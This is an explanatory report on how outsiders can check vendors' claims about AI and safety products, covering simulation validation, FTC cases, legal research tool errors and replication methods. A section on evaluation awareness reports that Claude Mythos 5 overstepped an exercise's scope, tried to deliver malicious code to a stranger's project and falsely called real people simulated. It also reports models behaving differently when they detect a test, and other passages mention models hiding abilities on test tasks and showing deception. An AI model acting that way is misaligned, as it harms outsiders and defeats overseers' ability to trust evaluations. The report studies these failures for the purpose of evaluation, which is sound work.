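|---|---|---|
| Masses | +0.090 (0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
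| Calcium deposits | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

The team called the two trials consistent, and for masses they agree well. But for calcium deposits, the simulation favoured tomosynthesis while the clinical trial leaned towards ordinary mammography. The gap is a little over two standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. The comparison therefore supports relying on the simulation more for masses than for calcium deposits. A reader could not have seen this from the simulation's own standard errors, because the one for calcium deposits was the smallest number in the table.

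A vendor also has to report the uncertainty that comes from its choices in building the simulation, such as how persistent the simulated patients are, how often they misspell drug names and which language model plays them. The vendor could vary these choices and publish the range of results. If the layer blocks 99.9 percent when patients ask once and 96 percent when they ask five times, the range is more useful to a hospital than either number.

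Finally, the developer states the conditions under which people can rely on the simulation. If the vendor has compared its simulated patients only with real English-speaking adults, a children's hospital can learn little from the result.

Even an unvalidated simulation can reveal failures before customers encounter them, and it can include situations too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a patient describing an overdose. One dangerous answer in a simulated conversation proves that the system can produce it. But the vendor needs to validate the simulation before using it to argue that such answers will be rare. The same applies to simulated results in a patent.

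### Models that recognise a test

A current AI model may detect from details of its surroundings that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result. A model of a heart valve, by contrast, behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing the valve. Researchers call the AI model's response to testing evaluation awareness, and it makes test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

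A model that recognises it is being tested can skew the results in either direction. It may behave unusually well because it realises someone is checking its conduct, so the test understates the danger. The test overstates the danger if the model thinks the situation is fake and does things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt.

Some of the most detailed measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which was investigating an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the exercise's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, after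 wrongly stating that the people it was targeting were simulated.

To find out whether other models would do something similar, AISI's researchers built 100 simulated scenarios, each containing a hacking exercise with a clearly stated target (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that their tool results were fabricated, which was true in these simulations.

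| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
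| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of independent runs. For Opus 5.5, 300 clean runs would give a bound of 1 percent if they were independent. But the researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios three times. If the three runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the effective sample would be 100 and the bound would be 3 percent. The true bound probably lies in between, and it applies only to scenarios like these.

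The Claude models released after Mythos 5 performed much better than it did. They were also much more likely to identify the exercise as a possible alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model sticks to what it should be doing. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45 percent of the time, and the newer Claude models were much more likely to answer correctly.

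Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. The newer models may well be safer, but the fall from 60 percent to zero on this test isn't enough for a buyer to conclude that.

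GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89 percent of runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real internet access. The researchers therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident. They still count its attempts as violations, because the exercise's instructions did not allow them even in a simulated world.

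A vendor might dismiss a bad result by arguing that its model knew it was in a simulation. This defence is weak because models can be wrong about this, as in the July incident, when Mythos 5 called real people simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of real internal traffic. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

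The researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and their answers when asked, which they acknowledge may not reflect what drove the behaviour. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026) that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mention unprompted that it was being tested, though both could tell tests from real use. A vendor that searches its logs for "this looks like a test" and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the model didn't recognise the test.

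Anthropic has tried to get around this by examining activity inside the model. An automated investigator reviews the internal signals from each audit conversation, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a significant choice. The judge found this in 43 percent of conversations for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These conversations were tests, so the figures don't show how often the models suspect a test in ordinary use.

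In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with a serious effort to measure how often its model recognises a test, but objects that it says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need this information most, because if a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, as Anthropic says it wants Claude to, even a high rate of awareness would do little damage to the results.

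A vendor could estimate the effect by running the same scenarios with and without the details that give a test away, and reporting both failure rates. It could also base scenarios on real work instead of invented stories. In part of their investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues had models continue from the record of the actual incident, with simulated tools in place of the real internet. OpenAI's simulation for Astra also drew on internal tasks for its coding agent. Realistic material helps but doesn't always solve the problem. AISI couldn't trust Astra's results even on the real record, because its suspicion of being tested was too high.

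Small vendors can also have this problem because of the models they build on. A simple filter that compares text with a list of rules can't recognise a test, but the chatbot underneath it might, and might then give fewer dangerous answers to simulated patients than to real ones. The vendor of the safety layer could check for this in a pilot at the hospital. The vendor would first record the failure rate its simulation predicts for the hospital's own conversations. Nurses would then label a sample of real answers without knowing which ones the layer had blocked. A layer that catches 99.9 percent of dangerous answers should miss about one in 1,000. If it missed 20 in 1,000, the hospital should trust the pilot's result over the simulation's.

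## Which vendors' safety claims failed when outsiders tested them?

Outside tests have contradicted vendors' claims about several products, sometimes by a wide margin. Some of these vendors had tested their products on the wrong material or hardly tested them at all. Others had a useful product but overstated what it could do.

Three of the cases come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the complaints were right. A settled complaint can still contain solid measurements, but readers have to distinguish them from the agency's allegations.

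### Figures from the wrong population

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. A wrong result can do harm, for example if a teacher relies on it to accuse a student of cheating. In October 2023 the company claimed on its website that the tool "can predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated".

According to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had neither built nor trained the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and posted it publicly on Hugging Face. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and advertised it mainly for marketing copy and other plain text.

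The students had also tested their model on non-academic text and published the results. The FTC alleges that Workado ran no tests of its own and used the students' figure for academic text. If so, the company could have found the problem by reading the rest of the results.

The FTC's announcement makes the size of the error easy to misread. It gives the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text as "just 53 percent", and in it an official compared the tool to a coin toss. According to the complaint, the model caught 53.2 percent of the AI-written non-academic texts, but its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI texts was 74.5 percent. If both figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of each kind, the model correctly identified about 96 percent of the human texts as human, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

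The tool therefore failed mainly by missing AI-written text. A marketer checking whether other people would recognise her copy as AI-written would have been falsely reassured about half the time. A student who had written his own essay faced a smaller risk of being wrongly flagged, at least on these numbers. Workado could not be reached for comment when the FTC announced the case, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*. The FTC finalised the settlement in August 2025.

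An older case involved more dangerous mistakes. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

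Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18 percent of all stays. About one alert in eight was correct.

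Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model first, as hospitals should before using it. In 2022 it released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records, which at least implies that a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals.

A later study of the older version, published by Kamran and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2024, suggests another reason for the high scores. The model did no better than chance when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Its predictions had apparently relied on signs of doctors' own suspicions, such as the tests they ordered, and a warning is of little use once the doctor already suspects sepsis.

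### Claims without an adequate test

IntelliVision, a Californian company, makes face recognition software for products such as home security panels. A resident registers a face and later scans it to get access. From 2018 to 2024 its website advertised "zero gender or racial bias". It also promised that its anti-spoofing technology would stop anyone from tricking the system with a photo or video. The company told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

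The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit, and IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* cites the public results, which showed that the software's error rates differed by people's sex and region of birth. In December 2023, none of IntelliVision's algorithms ranked among the 100 best at avoiding false non-matches, which occur when software fails to match two photos of the same person.

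IntelliVision did somewhat better in tests where the software searches a database for a face. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company's 2022 algorithm ranked 74th in one category and 95th in another. These NIST results contradict the company's claim of a high rank, although a low rank doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate, because the best algorithms may differ very little.

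The results also contradict IntelliVision's claim of "zero bias" if bias means unequal error rates, but the company had not defined the word. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition of bias. He supported the complaint anyway, because a company that leaves such a word undefined must be able to support every reasonable reading of it.

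For the anti-spoofing claim, the FTC instead alleges that IntelliVision's tests were not good enough to support an unqualified promise that the protection would always work, and that the company had not checked whether it worked equally well for different demographic groups. The FTC does not allege that anybody fooled the system with a photo, and the technology may work well.

The FTC also alleges that IntelliVision advertised "millions of faces" but trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, plus variants it generated from those images. The variants may help the software cope with different lighting or angles, but they don't add new people. The settlement became final in January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

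Evolv Technologies sells walk-through weapons scanners to stadiums, hospitals and schools. It promoted its Express scanner as an AI-powered alternative to metal detectors and said people could walk through with their bags on and their pockets full. The FTC alleges that Evolv claimed the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors.

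The most informative measurements come from a 2021 field test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, run by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security at the University of Southern Mississippi. Evolv released a 25-page report in which its scanner did fairly well. A longer, 52-page report became public only because someone mistakenly sent it to IPVM, a technology publication that had filed a public records request. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, the longer report showed that the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns and caught only 58 percent of knives.

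Evolv had described the centre as "a trusted, fully independent third party". In a second concurring statement, Ferguson summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. These remain allegations, but the 58 percent figure was measured, and the public was not meant to see it.

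Raising the scanner's sensitivity can also raise its false alarm rate, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting. The FTC says that in October 2022 scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the agency says, the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent.

New York City's 2024 subway trial had a much lower false alarm rate. Police ran 2,749 scans at 20 stations and recorded 118 false positives, or 4.29 percent, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. CBS News adds that they recovered 12 knives and no guns. Even if all 12 knives set off the alarm, about nine in ten alarms were false. The trial could not show how many weapons the scanners missed, because measuring that requires testers to carry known weapons through, as they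 did in Ohio.

Evolv (2024) did not admit wrongdoing. It said the dispute was about past marketing language, and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". It pointed to guns its scanners had found in schools, and said it had always encouraged customers to run their own tests. Some schools could cancel their contracts, which covered about 237 of Evolv's 5,323 installed scanners.

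Evolv is right that the settlement restricts what it may claim and does not take the scanners out of use. But the complaint alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, which is hard to describe as a complaint about language alone. At high schools in the Rockford, Illinois, school district, the scanners detected five knives but also repeatedly raised alarms over harmless objects such as laptops.

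Evolv seems to have kept growing despite the case. The company added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

Even developers that test their defences may test them too gently. In 2025, researchers defeated 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). In the originally reported tests, attacks on most of these defences had almost never succeeded.

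### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell databases that many lawyers use to look up cases and statutes. By early 2024, both also offered AI tools that answer legal questions in prose. By then, courts had already reprimanded lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both relied on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in a podcast that the technique "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

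Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these tools with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not later drop the ones the tools answered well. The set consisted of 80 general research questions, 70 about particular places or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts and 22 with a false premise. One of these asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with stealing sunlight from solar panels.

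The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused the question, missed the point or gave no sources. A separate grader, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85 percent of the time.

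| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | At least 17% |

With about 200 questions, chance could shift the hallucination rates by 5 to 7 percentage points in either direction, which is too little to bring them close to zero. A tool can also lower its rate by declining to answer. With incomplete answers left out, Lexis+ AI was wrong about 20 percent of the time and the Westlaw tool 44 percent.

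All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database, which gave some support to the vendors' more modest claim that retrieval reduces errors. But when only the questions each system answered were counted, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

One of the vendors' several objections led to a retest. The study's first version, in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a collection of guides and checklists, but not its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters complained that this was the wrong product for the questions. LawSites largely agreed in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), but also reported that the company had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. Thomson Reuters then let them test it, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated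 nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

LexisNexis objected that the definition of a hallucination was too broad. Its promise covered only linked citations, meaning that each link would lead to a real document. In one test, Lexis+ AI answered incorrectly, describing a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, but its citation linked to a real case that discussed the standard.

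The study therefore does not refute the promise as LexisNexis explained it. But a lawyer who sees "hallucination-free" in an advertisement will probably expect correct answers, and the researchers argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice. The Thomson Reuters executive could make a similar defence, since he had been talking about made-up cases and statutes in the same interview.

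Thomson Reuters also said that the Westlaw tool was about 90 percent accurate in its own tests, "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included types of questions customers rarely ask. But the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and less accurate on the kinds lawyers ask in practice, so the unusual questions don't explain the lower score. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. If Thomson Reuters left out incomplete answers, the study's comparable figure would be 56 percent instead of 42.

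LexisNexis also objected that it had upgraded its product in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing it. Yet in a marketing piece, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company promoted its lead over Ask Practical Law AI, the comparison that LawSites had criticised as unfair.

These error rates are out of date because both companies have since released new products, LexisNexis' Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters' new CoCounsel in August 2025, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*. The evaluation company Vals AI published a newer test in October 2025, with 200 questions on US law. It covered ChatGPT and three specialist tools from smaller vendors (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), and all four scored higher than the lawyers used for comparison.

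LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were missing from that test. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* quotes Vals AI as saying that vendors had signed up for the legal research part of an earlier study, but opted out once it became a separate report. LexisNexis had also withdrawn from the sections published in February 2025, after an initial evaluation, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The newer results suggest that AI legal research has improved a great deal, but a lawyer can't use them to estimate the error rate of either company's current product.

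### A claim that has held up so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, says its cars are safer than human drivers. Some of the best evidence comes from insurance. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, which covered more than 500,000 claims.

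| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 |

With only two injury claims, luck could have helped. But even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about seven claims, is less than a third of what human drivers would have produced.

This is better evidence than an internal simulation. The cars were on public roads, and the people who filed the claims did not work for Waymo, so the company could not decide which collisions to leave out. Federal rules also require operators to report crashes, and Waymo publishes crash data that outsiders can analyse. However, Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is not fully independent verification.

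Critics point out that the cars operate only in certain areas, so a fair comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the human drivers to those conditions. The study adjusted for location but could not adjust for every difference between the two groups.

Claims about fatal crashes are harder to check because such crashes are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. This is the rule of three again, applied to a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The insurance study covered less than a tenth of that distance.

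A good average safety record can also hide a specific weakness. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The evidence supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars cause fewer injury claims than human drivers where they operate, but not that they handle every situation safely.

### When a company's own tests go against it

Self-testing can also produce results that cost the company money. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

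OpenAI gave up a release in a very competitive market, so these tests can evidently produce results it does not want. That is some reason to take its other internal tests more seriously. But the decision came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when a bad release would have been unusually damaging. The decision also doesn't show how often the same tests would miss a problem, because a model that wrongly passed would have gone on sale.

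### Why the known cases give no failure rate

Outsiders do not choose which claims to test at random, so the number of failures here can't show that most safety claims are false. Magesh and colleagues picked products whose vendors had made unusually strong promises. NBC Chicago looked into a scanner after stabbings at schools that used it. Regulators have limited staff and little reason to investigate a claim that nobody doubts.

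Suppose vendors make 1,000 safety claims and 100 of them are false. Investigators examine half of the false claims, because customers have complained about them, but only 2 percent of the true ones. They therefore examine 50 false claims and 18 true ones. About 74 percent of the claims they examine are false, compared with 10 percent of all claims.

Publicity makes the difference larger because failed claims get more coverage than accurate ones. If Workado's detector had been 98 percent accurate on marketing copy, the FTC would have had no case to announce, and few newspapers would have reported that the claim was true.

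In the same example, investigators never look at the other 50 false claims, so those failures go uncounted. Vendors can add to the uncounted failures by refusing access, as Thomson Reuters did at first, or by withdrawing from a comparison. Some investigations also end without an answer. Texas, for instance, settled with Pieces Technologies without anyone publishing the true error rate of the company's summaries. The known cases therefore exaggerate how often a claim fails when somebody checks it, but they also leave out an unknown number of failures.

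To estimate a real failure rate, researchers would have to pick claims at random and test all of them, including the believable ones. Chaudhury and Mahule each reviewed a collection of claims, but they examined the documentation, not whether the products worked. NIST's face recognition programme comes closer for one type of product, since it runs the software itself and publishes the results, good or bad. But a developer that expects to do badly can choose not to enter.

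## What does it take to replicate a vendor's result?

Thomson Reuters refused three times to let researchers test its Westlaw tool, and outsiders learned the tool's error rate only after the company relented. Besides access to the product, a checker needs to know how the vendor tested it and needs the right to publish. If the vendor has secrets, the two sides need an arrangement that protects them and still allows an honest check.

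### Three checks, from weakest to strongest

The weakest check is to rerun the vendor's own test. Suppose the vendor of the invented safety layer reports that the layer missed 2 of 1,000 dangerous chatbot answers. The vendor gives those answers to a university laboratory, which runs them through the same version of the layer and counts the misses with the same code. If the laboratory counts 40 misses, the published figure is wrong or came from a different version. If it also counts 2, the vendor counted correctly, but the 1,000 answers may have been unusually easy to catch.

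Replication is stronger because it tests the same claim on new data. Here, that means 1,000 more answers that nurses have judged dangerous, from the same chatbot. Replication can show that the vendor's rate held only for its own cases, perhaps because its engineers had tuned the layer on them. It will probably miss weaknesses that ordinary conversations seldom trigger.

The strongest check deliberately looks for failures. The laboratory could hire people to get dangerous advice past the layer by misspelling drug names, switching languages or spreading a request over several messages, and let them adjust their approach after each attempt. One success refutes a claim that the layer "cannot" fail. Researchers used this approach in 2025 to defeat 12 published defences. But a 30 percent success rate for attackers doesn't mean that 30 percent of ordinary patients will get dangerous advice, so this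 check can't replace the other two.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers should treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. On this view, a score of 99.9 percent is less informative than the 0.1 percent of cases that failed. Few researchers seem to get such tests from outsiders. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie coded it alone. The papers were research articles, not vendor documents.

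### What the checker needs

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A fixed version of the model and product | The vendor updates the product, and the checker tests something else |
| The prompts and settings | A single extra sentence in a prompt can change the score a lot |
| The surrounding software | The model may lack tools that it had in the vendor's test |
| The scoring code and guidelines | The two sides count different things as failures |
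| The raw outputs | Nobody can tell whether the product behaved differently or the graders did |
| Enough queries | The sample is too small to support or refute a claim about rare failures |
| The right to publish | The public hears only about checks that went well |

Even a checker who has all of this may not get the same outputs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Outputs can still differ with the randomness turned off. As Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, the arithmetic inside a model can give slightly different results depending on the software routine, the number of requests that a server processes together and the order in which it adds numbers. A tiny difference can change one word, which can change every word that follows.

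A checker who has the vendor's raw outputs can score the saved answers and see whether at least the scoring agrees with the vendor's. The maker of a simple filter can avoid the problem of chatbot answers varying between runs by supplying saved answers as test cases, since the filter should treat the same text the same way each time.

### What a checker can't see through an interface

Most outsiders can use a commercial model only through an interface (API), which accepts requests and returns answers. This is a reasonable way to test what customers get, including any filters around the model, but testers can't see what runs behind the interface.

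*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing. The provider could switch to a smaller model at busy times, store the model's weights less precisely, change its hidden instructions or give the model less time to reason. A checker can compare the answers statistically with a reference sample, but Song reports that such comparisons fail when the provider swaps the model for 20 percent of requests or fewer.

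A provider could also recognise an auditor and serve them a better-behaved model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called "fairwashing", in which users get a biased model and auditors get an unbiased one. Meta did something milder and less secretive when it submitted a chat-tuned version of Llama 4 to LMArena and released a different version to the public.

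Testing through an interface also gives the provider the questions in readable form, and they may end up in the training data of a later model, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. A contract can forbid the provider to keep the questions, but the tester has to trust the provider to comply.

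Other kinds of access answer different questions:

- With the model's weights, a checker can run an unchanging copy as often as necessary, keep the questions private and study the activity inside the model. The weights alone don't include the filters and hidden instructions in the product, so the checker still needs to test the product too.
- The vendor's logs show how many tests it ran, which ones it left out of the whitepaper and what happened with real users.
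- Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, which is difficult to establish from the model's answers.

Large developers guard their models' weights because the weights are valuable and could be dangerous if misused. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

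### Terms that forbid testing or publication

A checker with an account may still lack permission to use it for testing. According to Stanford HAI, in February 2025 leading companies' policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. Companies had sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. Many prominent AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Companies revise their terms often, so a checker needs to read the current ones.

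Other terms restrict publication. Database companies have long used licences that forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. These "DeWitt clauses" are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Outsiders who get access to confidential material usually sign a special contract. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

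In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor" for outside testing, in which a company would promise not to ban or sue people who test its models in good faith. Companies' own promises, established customs for reporting flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice already give similar protection to people who look for security flaws in ordinary software.

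Companies reasonably worry that someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and that a published jailbreak could help people misuse the model. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only researchers who follow established practices, and would try to avoid leaving a gap in liability for harm. Before buying the safety layer, a hospital can take the simpler step of asking for a contract that lets it test the product and share the results with other hospitals.

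### When two results disagree

Suppose the laboratory runs its 1,000 new dangerous answers through the layer and finds 9 misses, while the vendor had reported 2 in 1,000. The laboratory's rate is 4.5 times as high, but both counts are small, so chance could have affected either.

If the layer had the same failure rate in both samples, each of the 11 failures would be equally likely to fall in either one, like the toss of a coin. The chance that the vendor's sample would contain two or fewer is:

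> (1 + 11 + 55) / 2^11 = 67 / 2,048 ≈ 0.033

The three numbers in brackets are the ways to place zero, one or two of the 11 failures in the vendor's sample. An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so statisticians double the result, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.065. Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 15. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05, so the replication suggests a problem but does not establish one. A layer that misses 5.5 dangerous answers in 1,000 could plausibly have produced both results.

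The hospital also needs to know whether it can rely on the advertised 0.2 percent, and the evidence against relying on it is much stronger. If the true rate for the laboratory's cases were 0.2 percent, a sample of 1,000 would contain nine or more misses only about once in 4,000 tries. The vendor may have tested honestly and been lucky, but the hospital should expect a higher rate than advertised.

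Larger samples would help settle whether the two tests really differ. If each side tested 2,000 answers and the rates stayed at 0.2 and 0.9 percent, the counts would be 4 and 18, with a p-value of about 0.004. Counts vary by chance, though, so if those were the true rates, two new samples of 2,000 would give a p-value below 0.05 about four times in five.

If the vendor refuses to test again, the laboratory can enlarge only its own sample. If it found 45 misses in 5,000 cases, the p-value would be about 0.02. Testing more cases than that would add little to the comparison, because the vendor's result would still be based on only two failures. The laboratory should also choose its sample size in advance, because a researcher who keeps adding cases until the p-value drops below 0.05 will report problems in many products that have none.

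If the difference is real, the two sides can look for its cause by changing one thing at a time. They might start by running the vendor's 1,000 cases on the laboratory's installation. About two misses would suggest that the version and settings match. Then each side's graders could label the other side's answers. If the vendor's graders judge six of the laboratory's nine missed dangers to be harmless, the two sides disagree about what "dangerous" means. If the graders agree, the remaining difference is in the cases, and the nurses can look for what the nine have in common.

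### Sealed systems and visits on site

NIST can test face recognition software without seeing how it works. Its procedure is roughly as follows:

1. NIST publishes a specification for how the software must accept photos and return results.
2. The developer turns its algorithm into a program that fits the specification, and sends the program without the source code.
3. NIST runs a few sample images to confirm that the program behaves the same way on its computers as on the developer's.
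4. NIST runs the program on large collections of photos that the developer has never seen.
5. NIST publishes the error rates.

NIST tests a developer's program on photos it keeps secret, and the developer doesn't have to reveal the program's design. A small vendor could submit its safety layer to a university laboratory on the same terms. The makers of the largest language models are less likely to agree, since they would have to send their weights. Someone would also have to compare the submitted program with the one the developer sells to confirm that they are the same.

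If the material can't leave the company, outside checkers can examine it there. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company and the checkers would first agree on which claim to review and what the checkers may publish. The checkers would then read the logs, choose test runs to examine and rerun some of them on the company's computers. The company would read a draft to correct factual errors, but would have no say over the conclusions.

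This approach needs no new technology and suits questions about records and decisions as well as scores. But it takes a lot of expert time, and the checkers may not know what the company hasn't shown them. Readers have to trust the checkers' summary because they can't see the evidence.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in the memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a statement of which software is running, which engineers call an attestation. Trask and colleagues use these two features to test a secret model on secret questions:

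1. The developer and the tester agree on the software that the enclave will run and the result that it will release.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer.
3. Each asks the chip for a signed fingerprint of the software and compares it with the fingerprint they expect.
4. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the tester sends the encrypted questions.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

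*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that knew the test questions might teach a model to hide its abilities on particular tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

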